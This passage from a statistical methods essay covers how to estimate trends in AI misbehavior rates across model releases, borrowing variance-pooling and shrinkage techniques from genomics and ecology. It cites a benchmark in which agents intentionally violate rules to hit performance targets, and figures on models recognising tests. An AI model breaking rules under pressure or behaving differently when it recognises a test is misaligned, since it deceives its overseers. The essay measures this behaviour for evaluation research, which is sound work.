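If several prompts are versions of one question, the analyst should keep them together when estimating the standard error. Kaplan repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their wordings, recalculates the result each time, and uses the spread of those results as the standard error. Kaplan also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true standard error may be around twice the published one.

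Urquhart and Kincaid (1999) compared plans for repeated ecological surveys of a region and found that returning to the same sites was far better for detecting a trend than drawing new sites each time. An evaluator who replaces all the scenarios with every release loses this advantage.

### Rates near zero

A straight line in percentage points eventually predicts impossible rates. The GPT family, which gains 14.9 points per version, would pass 100% six versions later if its trend continued, and the Gemini Pro family would fall below zero after four. A straight line on the log-odds scale always gives a rate between 0 and 100%. It also allows version-level variation, measured in percentage points, to shrink as the rate approaches zero. A deviation of 0.24 in log-odds is about 5 points at a rate of 30% but only about half a point at 2%.

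The standard error of the log-odds is approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)) for a rate p in n independent runs. For a rare behavior, this is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures. The GPT family's log-odds rose by 1.39, with a standard error of 0.54 without pairing, so the odds of misbehavior probably rose between 1.4-fold and 11-fold. About three-quarters of the variance comes from the older version, which failed only five times, so an evaluator who wants a more precise ratio should rerun that version first. The newer version contributes about three-quarters of the variance of the difference in percentage points, so rerunning it first is better for estimating that difference.

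The log-odds of a rate of zero are infinite, but a count of zero still carries information. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 2.5% gives the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval:

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 40 scenarios, the limit is 8.8%, so a model that fails about one in 11 scenarios overall could still pass all 40. Zero failures in 4,100 independent scenarios would lower the limit to 0.09%, but running the same 40 scenarios about 100 times each wouldn't, because the model may fail in situations that the test leaves out.

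A common fix for zero counts is to add half a failure and half a success to each version's counts before taking logs. If one version fails in none of 40 scenarios and the next fails in four, this gives a change of 2.3 in log-odds. Adding a tenth instead gives 3.8, so the estimate depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. Modeling the counts directly and reporting an interval for each version is safer. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need this adjustment, gives a p-value of 0.12 for zero against four. The rise could be important, but 40 scenarios per version are too few to establish it.

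### The standard error of a slope

Call the variance of the version-level deviations ω² and the variance of a single run σ². If an evaluator gives each version n independent runs, each score has a variance around the line of ω² + σ²/n. The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the scores, in which round t has the weight (t − t̄)/Σ(t − t̄)². Squaring the weights and adding up the variances gives

Var(β̂) = (ω² + σ²/n) / Σ(t − t̄)².

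Extra runs reduce only σ²/n. Extra rounds increase the denominator, especially if they are far from the average time.

Take three equally spaced rounds, a failure rate near 30% and an ω of 5 percentage points. The variance of one run is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the denominator is (−1)² + 0² + 1² = 2. With 80 runs per version, the standard error is

√[(0.0025 + 0.21/80)/2] = 0.051,

or 5.1 points per round. With 8,000 runs per version, it is still 3.6 points. The evaluator has paid for 100 times as many runs and reduced the error by less than a third. Even then, and even if ω is already known, a trend has to be about 7 points per round to stand out from zero.

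In this example, 84 runs make the sampling variance equal to the version-level variance. About 340 runs bring the standard error within 12% of the lowest value that extra runs could achieve. If ω were 2 points, making the two variances equal would take about 525 runs, so the value of extra runs depends heavily on ω.

The retraining experiments described earlier give a rough idea of ω. The standard deviation was 3.44 points for Chang and colleagues' small models and about 4 points in Fraser and colleagues' most variable case. The variation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* was probably larger, about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points.

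By contrast, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found very similar rates of behaviour across five repeats of one training setting, each with a fresh random sample of documents, even though each rate came from only about 200 to 245 usable answers. But the repeats covered only one setting on one model. New releases also differ in their training data and methods, so they may lie off a straight line for those reasons too. An ω of 5 points is therefore plausible for some behaviours, but nobody has established it for the leading models.

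The formula should include ω² when the target is the training tendency, but not when the target is the difference between two particular models.

If the rounds have different numbers of runs, the analyst should weight each round by 1/(ω² + σ²/n). In the example above, a version with 4,000 runs should get only about twice the weight of one with 80, because both may lie equally far off the line.

The formula also assumes that deviations in different rounds are independent. But releases built on the same pretrained model may share a deviation, so neighbouring releases may fall above or below the line together. Tiao, Meng and colleagues (1998) studied this problem in environmental records. The time needed to detect a trend of 5% per decade ranged from about ten years to more than 20, and increased with the size of the noise and its correlation from one time to the next.

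### More rounds or more runs

The next table applies the formula to different ways of dividing a budget, with the same 30% failure rate and an ω of 5 points. An interval is the original gap between versions, and the slope is the change per interval.

| Rounds | Time covered | Runs per round | Total runs | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 intervals | 120 | 240 | 4.6 points |
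| 3 | 2 intervals | 80 | 240 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 2 intervals | 48 | 240 | 5.2 points |
| 3 | 2 intervals | 8,000 | 24,000 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 2 intervals | 4,800 | 24,000 | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 3 intervals | 60 | 240 | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 4 intervals | 48 | 240 | 2.6 points |

Adding rounds within the same period makes little difference. With only 240 runs, concentrating them on the first and last versions is slightly better, but then there is no way to check whether the trend was linear. With 24,000 runs, sampling error almost disappears, and testing extra versions in the middle helps because it averages out version-level deviations.

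Covering a longer period helps much more. Four versions with 60 runs each estimate the slope slightly better than three versions with 8,000 runs each, with a hundredth as many runs in total. This advantage depends on the trend staying linear, which becomes less likely as the period grows and developers change their methods.

*Survey design for broad-scale, territory-based occupancy monitoring of a raptor* reports a similar pattern in simulations of hawk surveys. Doubling the length of the study from 10 to 20 years improved precision and the chance of detecting a decline more than any other change to the standard design. In a 10-year study, increasing the number of visits from two to six did not raise the chance of detecting a decline to 80%.

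Biologists have to choose between rounds and replicates more directly, since each extra sample can go to either. Sefer, Kleyman and Bar-Joseph (2016), in *Tradeoffs between Dense and Replicate Sampling Strategies for High-Throughput Time Series Experiments*, analysed the choice with a theoretical model and real expression data. At reasonable noise levels, sampling more time points gave better estimates of expression at unsampled times than repeating the same time points did. Expression at neighbouring times is correlated, so a nearby sample gives some of the same information as a replicate and also helps show the shape of the curve. Sefer and colleagues take this as support for the many time courses run without replicates.

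*grandR* used simulations to compare taking six samples at 0, 4 and 8 hours, twice each, with taking them at 0, 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 hours, once each. Estimates of how long short-lived RNA survives varied significantly less with six time points. If half of an RNA disappears every hour, only a sixteenth remains after four hours, so the three-time design has no samples during most of the decline.

More replicates can be a better choice than more time points when researchers already know what shape to look for. *Improved Statistical Methods Enable Greater Sensitivity in Rhythm Detection for Genome-Wide Data* split 12 or 24 simulated samples between replicates and time points in different ways, and found that more replicates detected daily rhythms better, provided there were at least four time points per cycle. *Methods detecting rhythmic gene expression are biologically relevant only for strong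 signal* gives the same advice. But guidelines quoted in *Circadian time series proteomics reveals daily dynamics in cartilage physiology* favour more time points for estimating a rhythm's timing or size.

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because their aims differ. Sefer and colleagues want to recover an unknown curve, while the rhythm studies test for a shape specified in advance. A straight line is also a shape specified in advance, which is why the two end points are the better choice in the table when runs are scarce. The smooth ups and downs that Sefer and colleagues want to recover would be noise to someone estimating a long-term slope.

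When a trend's shape is unknown, adding time points also eventually stops helping. Bar, who developed a method for denoising short expression series, recommends at least five to seven time points and found little benefit from more. Few safety evaluations have that many rounds.

The biological results don't carry over directly to model releases, because another run of the same AI model is only a technical replicate and doesn't reduce ω². Evaluators also can't test a future release today by giving up some runs, but they can extend the series backwards by testing older versions that are still available. Checkpoints from one training run may share a deviation, so ten of them may be less informative about future models than ten separately trained models would be.

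### Stopping rules save runs, not rounds

If extra runs soon stop helping, evaluators can end a test early and spend the money elsewhere. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a program developed for this at the UK AI Security Institute. As results arrive, optstop updates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability if the statistical model is right. By default, it stops when a 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide, but it can also stop once further runs hardly narrow the interval. It can stop repeating one item while it continues with others, or stop testing a model on a whole task.

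Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with three types of score and three levels of performance. Almost every setting had 200 items with ten repetitions each, or 2,000 trials. Pilditch ran them all and then checked where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. For yes-or-no scores, the average saving was 73%.

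In the three-round example, cutting the 2,000 trials per version by 73% would raise the standard error of the slope only from 3.6 to 3.8 points, if the trials are independent. Running all 2,000 on every version wouldn't provide the missing fourth round. The evaluator could instead put the saved effort into testing an older version or writing new scenarios.

Early stopping is riskier for rare behaviors, because a short run of good results can produce a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. Pilditch designed this rule for rare successes on difficult tasks, but a safety evaluator would need similar caution with rare failures. Optstop's model for yes-or-no scores also keeps each item's rate between 0.25% and 99.75%, so it is unsuitable for showing that a failure is rarer than one in 400.

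The items within a group must also be exchangeable, and their order should be random, since a test that starts with easy items could stop before reaching the difficult ones. The decision to stop could also be invalid if the model changes during the evaluation. In one set of simulations with yes-or-no scores, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An analyst who used those intervals to compute standard errors for a slope would be overconfident.

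An evaluator who checks an ordinary 95% interval after every batch, and stops as soon as it excludes zero, will report too many false changes. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that stay as reliable as stated no matter when the evaluator stops. It also uses earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly and to choose which ones to ask. The intervals remain valid even if those predictions are poor. Using earlier results this way borrows strength to estimate one score more efficiently, but it doesn't adjust a trend.

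Guarantees of this kind can require many runs. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a rule for certifying which answer a model gives most often to a question. Even if every answer is identical, the rule can't stop before the 53rd sample, so it saves no samples when the budget is 20. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This range is a practical guide to diminishing returns rather than a guarantee, since 50 independent samples of a single prompt with a 30% failure rate still leave a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

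The same problem arises with rounds if an evaluator tests for a trend after every release and announces one the first time the result is significant, because each test is another chance to be misled by noise. The evaluator can avoid this by deciding in advance how many releases to include, but a dangerous change may need attention before the last of them arrives. In that case the evaluator can use a method designed for repeated testing, or report the latest model's failure rate without claiming a trend.

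## Pool the noise estimates across series

With only a few replicates, the standard error of a change is itself a poor estimate, and the other series can help improve it. Pooling the noise estimates does not alter the estimated changes, so it is more cautious than shrinking the changes.

### Genes that look steady by chance

The *t-statistic* is the estimated change divided by its estimated standard error. Four replicates of a gene give a variance estimate with three degrees of freedom. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, this estimate has a 4% chance of being less than a tenth of the gene's true variance. With three replicates, the chance is almost 10%. In an experiment on 20,000 genes, the estimate would be this low for about 800 genes if each had four replicates, or 1,900 if each had three. Their t-statistics would be more than three times too large, so many of these genes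 would rank near the top even if they hadn't changed.

The ordinary t-test allows for poor variance estimates by requiring a larger t-statistic when there are few degrees of freedom. This makes the false-positive rate correct on average over all genes, but Ignatiadis and Sen (2023) prove in *Empirical partially Bayes multiple testing and compound χ² decisions* that the rate can far exceed the intended one among genes with a very small estimated variance. The higher threshold also makes the test weak, because few genes with real changes can reach it.

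If biologists instead ignored the variances and ranked genes by the size of the change, the noisiest genes would tend to come first.

### The moderated variance

Smyth (2004) developed a compromise between these two rankings in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*. This compromise is the basis of limma, a software package that became standard for microarrays and is also widely used for RNA-seq.

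Let σ² be a gene's true variance and s² its estimate, with d degrees of freedom. Smyth's model has two parts:

s² ~ σ²χ²_d/d and 1/σ² ~ χ²_{d₀}/(d₀s₀²).

Here χ²_d is the distribution of a sum of d squared standard normal variables. The first part describes the sampling error in s², and the second is a prior for how true variances differ between genes. The typical variance is s₀², and d₀ measures how similar the variances are. If d₀ is very large, the genes all have nearly the same variance.

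Write w for 1/σ². The prior density of w is proportional to w^(d₀/2 − 1) exp(−w d₀s₀²/2), and the likelihood of the observed s² is proportional to w^(d/2) exp(−w d s²/2). Their product is

w^((d₀ + d)/2 − 1) exp(−w(d₀s₀² + d s²)/2),

which is a gamma distribution with mean (d₀ + d)/(d₀s₀² + d s²). Since w is one over the variance, Smyth takes the reciprocal of this mean as the *moderated variance*:

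s̃² = (d₀s₀² + d s²)/(d₀ + d).

This is a weighted average of the typical variance and the gene's own. The *moderated t-statistic* is the estimated change divided by s̃√v, where v depends only on the design. For an average of four measurements, v is 1/4, and for a slope it is 1/Σ(t − t̄)². If the gene hasn't changed, the statistic follows a t-distribution with d₀ + d degrees of freedom. The d₀ extra degrees of freedom come from using the other genes to estimate the noise.

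Smyth estimates d₀ and s₀² from the logarithms of all the genes' estimated variances. Under the model, the variance of these logarithms across genes is

ψ′(d/2) + ψ′(d₀/2),

where ψ′ is the trigamma function, a standard function that decreases as its argument grows. The first term comes from sampling error and is known in advance, so any spread beyond it must come from real differences between genes. If there is no extra spread, Smyth sets d₀ to infinity and gives every gene the same variance. Once d₀ is known, the average of the logarithms gives s₀².

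Smyth applied the method to zebrafish with a mutation in the gene BMP2. Four microarrays compared mutant with normal fish, which left three degrees of freedom for each of 8,448 spots. The estimates were d₀ = 4.17 and s₀² = 0.0509. In the formula, sampling error contributes 0.93 to the variance of the log sample variances, and differences between genes contribute 0.61.

One spot, fb26b10, showed an average change of 1.09 on a log₂ scale, or slightly more than a doubling. Its ordinary t-statistic was 39.13, the highest among the 30 spots that Smyth lists. That implies a standard error of 0.028 and a variance s² of 0.0031, about a sixteenth of the typical value. The moderated variance is

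s̃² = (4.17 × 0.0509 + 3 × 0.0031)/(4.17 + 3) = 0.0309.

The standard error becomes √(0.0309/4) = 0.088, and the moderated t-statistic is 1.09/0.088 = 12.4. The spot falls from first to joint 15th on the list.

Another spot, fb85d05, had the largest change on the list, a fall of 2.69, but also a high variance of 0.34. Moderation halves that variance, which raises the absolute value of the spot's t-statistic from 9.2 to 13.0. After moderation, the two copies of BMP2 on the array rank first and second, followed by the two copies of Dlx3, a known target of BMP2. Ranking by the ordinary t-statistic or by the size of the change gives a different order.

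Although the t-statistic for fb26b10 fell by two-thirds, the evidence that it changed became stronger. The ordinary t-statistic of 39.13, with three degrees of freedom, has a p-value of about 1 in 27,000, while the moderated t-statistic of 12.4, with 7.17 degrees of freedom, has one of about 1 in 240,000. With 8,448 tests, a strict (Bonferroni) correction requires a p-value below about 1 in 170,000. An ordinary t-statistic would have to exceed 72, and none of the 30 listed spots comes close. A moderated t-statistic needs to reach only about 12, and around 20 of the spots do.

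The improvement over a whole list of genes can be smaller. Smyth simulated 15,000 genes, 300 of which had changed, and the results give the chance that a changed gene ranks above an unchanged one. When the true variances were nearly equal, this chance was 75.0% when ranking by the ordinary t-statistic and 77.1% when ranking by either the moderated t-statistic or the size of the change. When the variances differed greatly, it was 74.8% for the ordinary t-statistic, 75.3% for the moderated one and only 68.8% for the size of the change. The moderated statistic's main advantage is that it adapts to both situations.

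Those simulations used Smyth's own model, which favours the method. In *Accurate Ranking of Differentially Expressed Genes by a Distribution-Free Shrinkage Approach*, Opgen-Rhein and Strimmer (2007) tested an alternative that assumes no particular distribution. It moves each gene's variance towards the median, and moves it further when the variances are less reliable. It ranked genes about as accurately as the moderated t-statistic in simulations and in three real datasets with known changes. The benefit of pooling therefore doesn't seem to depend on the exact shape of Smyth's prior.

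### Correlated time points

In a time course, each gene has a whole table of variances and covariances, its covariance matrix S. Tai and Speed moderate this matrix with a formula of the same form as Smyth's:

S̃ = (νΛ + (n − 1)S)/(ν + n − 1).

Here n is the number of replicates, Λ is a typical covariance matrix for the genes, and ν corresponds to d₀. They estimate ν by adapting Smyth's procedure to the variances at each time point, and they estimate Λ from the average of all the genes' matrices.

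To test whether a gene's average profile x̄ differs from zero, Tai and Speed calculate

T̃² = n x̄′S̃⁻¹x̄,

which is a squared t-statistic extended to several times at once. It requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, and S has no inverse when there are fewer replicates than time points. With four replicates and six time points, for instance, S shows no variation in at least three directions, and a change in one of those would seem infinitely significant.

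For any nonzero combination a of time points, a′Λa is greater than zero, and the moderated variance a′S̃a is at least ν/(ν + n − 1) times a′Λa. S̃ therefore always has an inverse. For combinations where one gene's replicates give no information about the noise, the estimate comes from the other genes.

In the thale cress experiment, the estimate of ν was 5, so with four replicates the common matrix had a weight of 5/(5 + 3), or about 63%. The top-ranked gene was PR1, which is well known for its role in plants' response to disease. Other genes of that type also ranked higher than they did by an ordinary F-statistic, which compares the averages at different times and treats their errors as independent. This is encouraging, but nobody knows every gene that responds, so the experiment can't show how many errors either ranking contains.

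The ranking also didn't depend much on ν. When Tai and Speed set the common matrix's weight to 40% or 80%, the new rankings correlated at 0.99 with the original. With almost no moderation, the correlation fell to 0.93, and to 0.90 among the top 859 genes.

Tai and Speed then simulated data so that they knew which genes changed over time. Each of the 100 datasets had 20,000 genes, 400 of which changed, with three replicates at each of eight time points. They compared nine statistics by their numbers of false positives and false negatives. Their own statistic and two close variants tied for best. Next came a version that pooled the variances but ignored correlations, then one that gave every gene the common matrix. An ordinary F-statistic did worse than all of these.

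The version that used each gene's full covariance matrix without pooling made many more errors than even the ordinary F-statistic. With three replicates, accounting for correlation increased errors unless the correlation estimate also used data from the other genes. Tai and Speed acknowledge that they simulated the data from their own model, so their method's advantage may be smaller on real data.

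Their statistic tests for any departure from a constant or zero profile. An evaluator looking for a steady rise or fall would do better to estimate one slope per series and moderate its variance.

### Series with unusual noise

A few genes with very large variances can increase the spread of the log-variances and so lower the estimate of d₀, which means the variances of all the other genes are shrunk less towards the typical value. Moderation also pulls these large variances down towards the typical value, which can make random swings in those genes look significant.

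Phipson, Lee and colleagues address both problems in *Robust hyperparameter estimation protects against hypervariable genes* (2016). Before estimating d₀ and s₀², they cap the largest 10% of the variances at the 90th percentile and raise the smallest 5% to the 5th percentile. Then they calculate the probability that each gene's variance came from the resulting prior. Ordinary genes keep the full d₀, but clear outliers get a much smaller one, which keeps the outliers' results close to those of an ordinary t-test.

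In simulations of 10,000 genes measured in two groups of three samples, the robust version gave fewer false discoveries and detected more of the 500 real changes when 250 genes were unusually variable. Without such genes, the two versions performed alike. No simulated gene was both unusually variable and truly changing, but an evaluator might care most about that combination, such as a model that has begun to behave dangerously in an unpredictable way.

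Phipson and colleagues also studied immune cells from four normal mouse embryos and three with a mutation. The robust estimate of d₀ was 14.1 for most genes, compared with 11.9 for the standard method, and it fell as low as 0.5 for outliers. Many of the outliers were genes whose activity differs between the sexes. The researchers later confirmed that two of the three mutant embryos were female and the other five embryos were male. The robust analysis had already given less weight to the genes affected by this imbalance, though the two methods still agreed on 286 significant results and disagreed on 56. In an evaluation, an unusually erratic behaviour could likewise point to an unrecorded difference between runs, such as a tool that sometimes failed.

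Noise can also vary in predictable ways. *limma powers differential expression analyses for RNA-sequencing and microarray studies* (Ritchie, Phipson and colleagues, 2015) explains that many technologies measure weakly expressed genes less reliably. Limma can therefore let the typical variance depend on a gene's average expression. Failure rates need a similar adjustment, because the variance of a single run is about 0.02 for a behaviour with a 2% failure rate and 0.21 for one with a 30% rate.

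Smyth's method also usually assumes that a gene is equally variable in both groups under comparison. In *Empirical partially Bayes two sample testing*, Ling, Hong and Ignatiadis (2025) simulated 5,000 genes with unequal variances, using three samples in one group and three to nine in the other. The ordinary equal-variance t-test gave too many false discoveries whenever the second group was larger. Welch's test, the usual remedy, also gave too many when the second group had at least two more samples than the first. Ling and colleagues controlled false discoveries by pooling information across genes about both groups' variances, or about the ratio between them. An evaluator would face the same problem if a new model's scores varied more than the old one's and the two models had different numbers of tests.

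### How the gain fades

In the moderated variance, the typical value has a weight of d₀/(d₀ + d), which shrinks as replicates are added. Smyth's second dataset compared eight normal mice with eight that lacked a gene involved in cholesterol transport. Most genes had 14 degrees of freedom and d₀ was 3.7, so the typical value had a weight of only 21%. Every method Smyth tried identified the same eight leading genes.

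The next table uses d₀ = 4, close to Smyth's estimates for the zebrafish and these mice. The last two columns show how many standard errors a 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate.

| Data | Degrees of freedom | Weight of the typical variance | Interval without pooling | Interval with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line through three model versions | 1 | 80% | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| Four replicates of a gene | 3 | 57% | 3.2 | 2.4 |
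| Two groups of eight mice | 14 | 22% | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 80 independent runs of one model | 79 | 5% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4,100 independent runs of one model | 4,099 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Most safety evaluations resemble the last two rows, so pooling would hardly change their estimates of sampling error. When each independent run passes or fails, the failure rate determines the variance, so there is no separate variance to estimate. If the runs come in groups, the degrees of freedom depend on the number of groups rather than the number of runs. Kaplan's 30 questions would leave 29 degrees of freedom, and the typical variance would have a weight of only 12%.

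Pooling is more useful when each score is expensive, as with a long audit or an expert's judgement. Suppose three experts audit the old version of a model and three others audit the new one, each scoring 20 behaviours out of ten. For one behaviour, the average rises by half a point and the experts within each group agree almost perfectly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ordinary t-statistic is 6.1. But if the standard deviation for the other behaviours is typically about one point, the close agreement on this one was probably luck. With d₀ equal to 4, the moderated standard deviation is 0.71 and the t-statistic falls to 0.9.

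The first row of the table is also relevant to large evaluations, because extra runs don't add degrees of freedom for estimating how far versions stray from a straight line. Measuring other behaviours could add them. For Anthropic's four figures on test recognition, treated as one series, the 95% interval for the slope was −0.3 to 7.1 points per release. If similar series added four degrees of freedom and had the same typical variance, the interval would be 1.3 to 5.5, which excludes zero. But every series uses the same model versions, so one oddly trained version could push many series off their lines together, and there would be fewer independent series than there seem to be.

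Having few series also makes d₀ uncertain. If the true value is 4 and each variance has four degrees of freedom, 10,000 genes would typically give an estimate between 3.9 and 4.1, while twenty behaviours would give anything from about 3 to 13, and sometimes infinity. Ignatiadis and Sen's guarantee that pooling controls false discoveries also applies only as the number of series grows large. When Tai and Speed altered the amount of moderation in their experiment, the rankings changed little, so a rough value of d₀ may be good enough for ranking behaviours by strength of evidence. It is less safe for deciding whether one change is statistically significant, so an evaluator should report how the answer varies over a plausible range of d₀.

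### False positives in large samples

Methods designed for small samples can go wrong in large ones. Li, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Exaggerated false positives by popular differential expression methods*, tested two RNA-seq programs, DESeq2 and edgeR, on 13 human datasets with 100 to 1,376 samples each. Both programs pool information about noise across genes and assume that a gene's counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a standard model for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce.

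One dataset had 51 samples from cancer patients before they took an immunotherapy drug and 58 from patients taking it. DESeq2 reported 144 changed genes and edgeR 319, but only 36 genes were on both lists. Li, Ge and colleagues shuffled the "before" and "during" labels at random 1,000 times, so any change the programs reported had to be false. DESeq2 reported more changed genes in 85% of the shuffled datasets than in the real data, and edgeR did so in 79%.

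The programs' most frequent false discoveries were genes that fitted the negative binomial model poorly and contained outliers. Li, Ge and colleagues recommended the Wilcoxon rank-sum test for groups of more than about eight samples. It uses only the order of the measurements, so one extreme value has little influence. In a further comparison on partly artificial data, it was the only one of six methods, including limma, that consistently kept false discoveries at the intended rate.

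Hejblum, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Neglecting the impact of normalization in semi-synthetic RNA-seq data simulations*, found a flaw in that further test. Li, Ge and colleagues had created unchanged genes by swapping counts between samples, and had then adjusted each sample for its total number of reads. A high count swapped into a sample with few reads became artificially large after the adjustment, creating a false difference. Li, Ge and colleagues had also skipped this adjustment for the Wilcoxon test alone, and that test failed too once the adjustment was applied. When Hejblum and colleagues adjusted the data before swapping, both limma and the Wilcoxon test controlled false discoveries adequately. Hejblum and colleagues still shared the concern about DESeq2 and edgeR.

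A second reply, *Winsorization greatly reduces false positives by popular differential expression methods* (Yang, Zhang and Chen, 2024), tried to repair those programs by capping each gene's counts at their 93rd percentile. In shuffled data, this removed on average 99.8% of edgeR's false discoveries and 98.2% of DESeq2's. It brought edgeR's error rate close to the intended level, but not DESeq2's.

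In their response to both replies, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) conceded the flaw in the partly artificial data but pointed out that it didn't affect the original shuffling test, in which every gene was unchanged. They also simulated negative binomial data without outliers and still found too many false discoveries from both programs, with or without capping. They suspect the programs estimate the spread of the counts inaccurately.

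The case against DESeq2 and edgeR in large samples is therefore fairly strong, but the one against limma mostly depended on the flawed test. Pooling probably isn't the main cause of the problems with DESeq2 and edgeR, since it should have little influence with more than 100 samples. A wrong assumption about the distribution still matters at that size, because more samples don't correct it.

Evaluators with many runs can use the same shuffling test on their own methods. For each scenario, they would randomly swap the labels of the old and new versions, keeping all the runs of one version together, then rerun the full analysis. They would repeat this many times. If a method that should report changes in 5% of the shuffled datasets does so in much more than 5%, its standard errors are too small. The test is of little use in a typical gene experiment, because six samples can be divided into two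 groups of three in only 20 ways, but 40 scenarios allow about a trillion label assignments. The test can't detect a change of judge or variation between training runs, because these differences between the versions are present in every scenario.

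## Shrink the changes: nine model families measured twice

With 80 runs per version, each series already gives a good estimate of its own sampling error, so pooling the noise estimates makes little difference. The changes between versions are much less certain. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the standard error of a change is often larger than the change itself. Results for the other families can help an analyst judge how much of a measured change to believe.

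### What James and Stein proved

Suppose an analyst has measured k changes, y₁ to y_k, whose true values are θ₁ to θ_k. The errors are independent and normal, and all have the same known standard error s. The obvious estimate of each true change is the measured one. In the 1950s Charles Stein proved that with three or more quantities, other estimates have a lower total squared error. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a simple formula for one. The version that shrinks towards the group's average ȳ is

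θ̂_i = ȳ + (1 − (k − 3)s²/S)(y_i − ȳ), where S = Σ(y_i − ȳ)².

With at least four series, this estimate has a lower expected total squared error, Σ(θ̂_i − θ_i)², than the raw measurements, whatever the true changes are. Three series are enough if the analyst shrinks towards a value chosen in advance. If the true changes are far apart, S is large, so the formula hardly moves the measurements and the gain is tiny.

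*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a textbook chapter, gives a short proof for shrinkage towards zero with s = 1. The estimate is then (1 − (k − 2)/S)y_i, with S = Σy_i². For any estimate,

(θ̂_i − θ_i)² = (y_i − θ̂_i)² − (y_i − θ_i)² + 2(θ̂_i − θ_i)(y_i − θ_i).

The average of the last term is twice the covariance of θ̂_i and y_i. For normal errors, integration by parts turns this covariance into the average of the derivative ∂θ̂_i/∂y_i. Adding up over all series gives a total expected error of

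E[Σ(y_i − θ̂_i)²] − k + 2E[Σ∂θ̂_i/∂y_i].

For the James–Stein estimate, the first sum is (k − 2)²/S and the derivatives add up to k − (k − 2)²/S. The total is therefore k − E[(k − 2)²/S], compared with exactly k for the raw measurements.

When nine series all have the same true change, shrinking the estimated changes towards their average cuts the expected total squared error from 9s² to 3s², where s is the standard error of each estimate. If the true changes vary with a standard deviation of s, shrinking cuts the total to 6s² on average.

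*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) tests the method on 18 baseball players, using each player's batting average over his first 45 at-bats to predict his average over the rest of the season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and improved the predictions for 15 players. The guarantee covers only the total error, so individual estimates can get worse, especially for unusual series.

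It also depends on the errors being independent and equal in size. James and Stein stated a result for uncorrelated errors that differ in size and needn't be normal, but it holds only if the shrinkage is cautious enough, and they did not yet have a formula they could seriously recommend for such data. The changes in an AI evaluation usually have unequal standard errors. The usual formula for that case comes from a model of how the true changes vary, so its reliability depends on that model.

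### The normal model

The model assumes that the true changes themselves follow a normal distribution:

y_i ~ N(θ_i, s_i²) and θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²).

Here μ is the average true change and τ is the *between-series spread*, the standard deviation of the true changes. For one series, the probability density of θ given the measurement y is proportional to

exp(−(y − θ)²/(2s²)) × exp(−(θ − μ)²/(2τ²)).

As a function of θ, this is a normal curve whose mean is an average of y and μ, weighted by 1/s² and 1/τ²:

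(y/s² + μ/τ²)/(1/s² + 1/τ²) = (τ²y + s²μ)/(s² + τ²).

Rearranging gives the shrinkage estimate

θ̂ = μ + (1 − B)(y − μ), where B = s²/(s² + τ²).

The *shrinkage factor* B is how far the estimate moves from the measurement toward the average, as a fraction of the distance between them. The estimate moves halfway if the series' standard error equals τ, and 90% of the way if the standard error is three times τ. (Some texts, including the textbook chapter, use B for the fraction that remains.) The variance of θ given y is (1 − B)s², so the estimate is more precise than the measurement if the model is right.

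When all the standard errors are equal, the average of (k − 3)/S under this model is 1/(s² + τ²). The James–Stein formula therefore estimates B as (k − 3)s²/S, which doesn't require knowing τ in advance.

Efron and Morris also applied the model to data with unequal standard errors, using toxoplasmosis rates in 36 cities in El Salvador. The most extreme rates came mainly from cities with imprecise data, so those rates shrank the most and the ranking of the cities changed. To use the same approach on AI models, an analyst first has to decide that the model families are similar enough to share a prior. The calculation below assumes they are.

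### Two versions, 40 scenarios

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Li and colleagues compare nine models with predecessors from the same families, all released in 2025. Each scenario gives an agent a role, rules to follow, a performance target and a simulated computer with files and tools. The "mandated" wording orders the agent to reach the target, while the "incentivized" wording only describes the target and what depends on it. Li and colleagues ran each wording once per model, at the setting that makes its answers least random.

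Four AI models scored each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more means an intentional violation. A run counted as misbehavior if the median score was at least 3. In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run was an intentional violation.

Li and colleagues calculated intervals with a bootstrap, resampling whole scenarios much as Kaplan resamples whole questions. In each of 10,000 draws, they used the same scenarios for the old and new versions, and they took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The intervals therefore cover uncertainty from the choice of scenarios, but not the differences that would appear if a developer trained the same model again.

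A normal 95% interval is 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors wide. Grok's interval runs from 11.3 to 34.8 points, so its standard error is about 23.5/3.92 = 6.0 points. The same calculation gives 5.4 points for GPT, 7.2 for Gemini Pro and 1.0 for Claude Opus.

### Estimate the average and the spread

Medical researchers do the same calculation in a meta-analysis, which combines results from studies whose true effects may differ. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* (Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues, 2015) describes 16 ways of estimating τ². The most common, by DerSimonian and Laird, is calculated directly from a formula.

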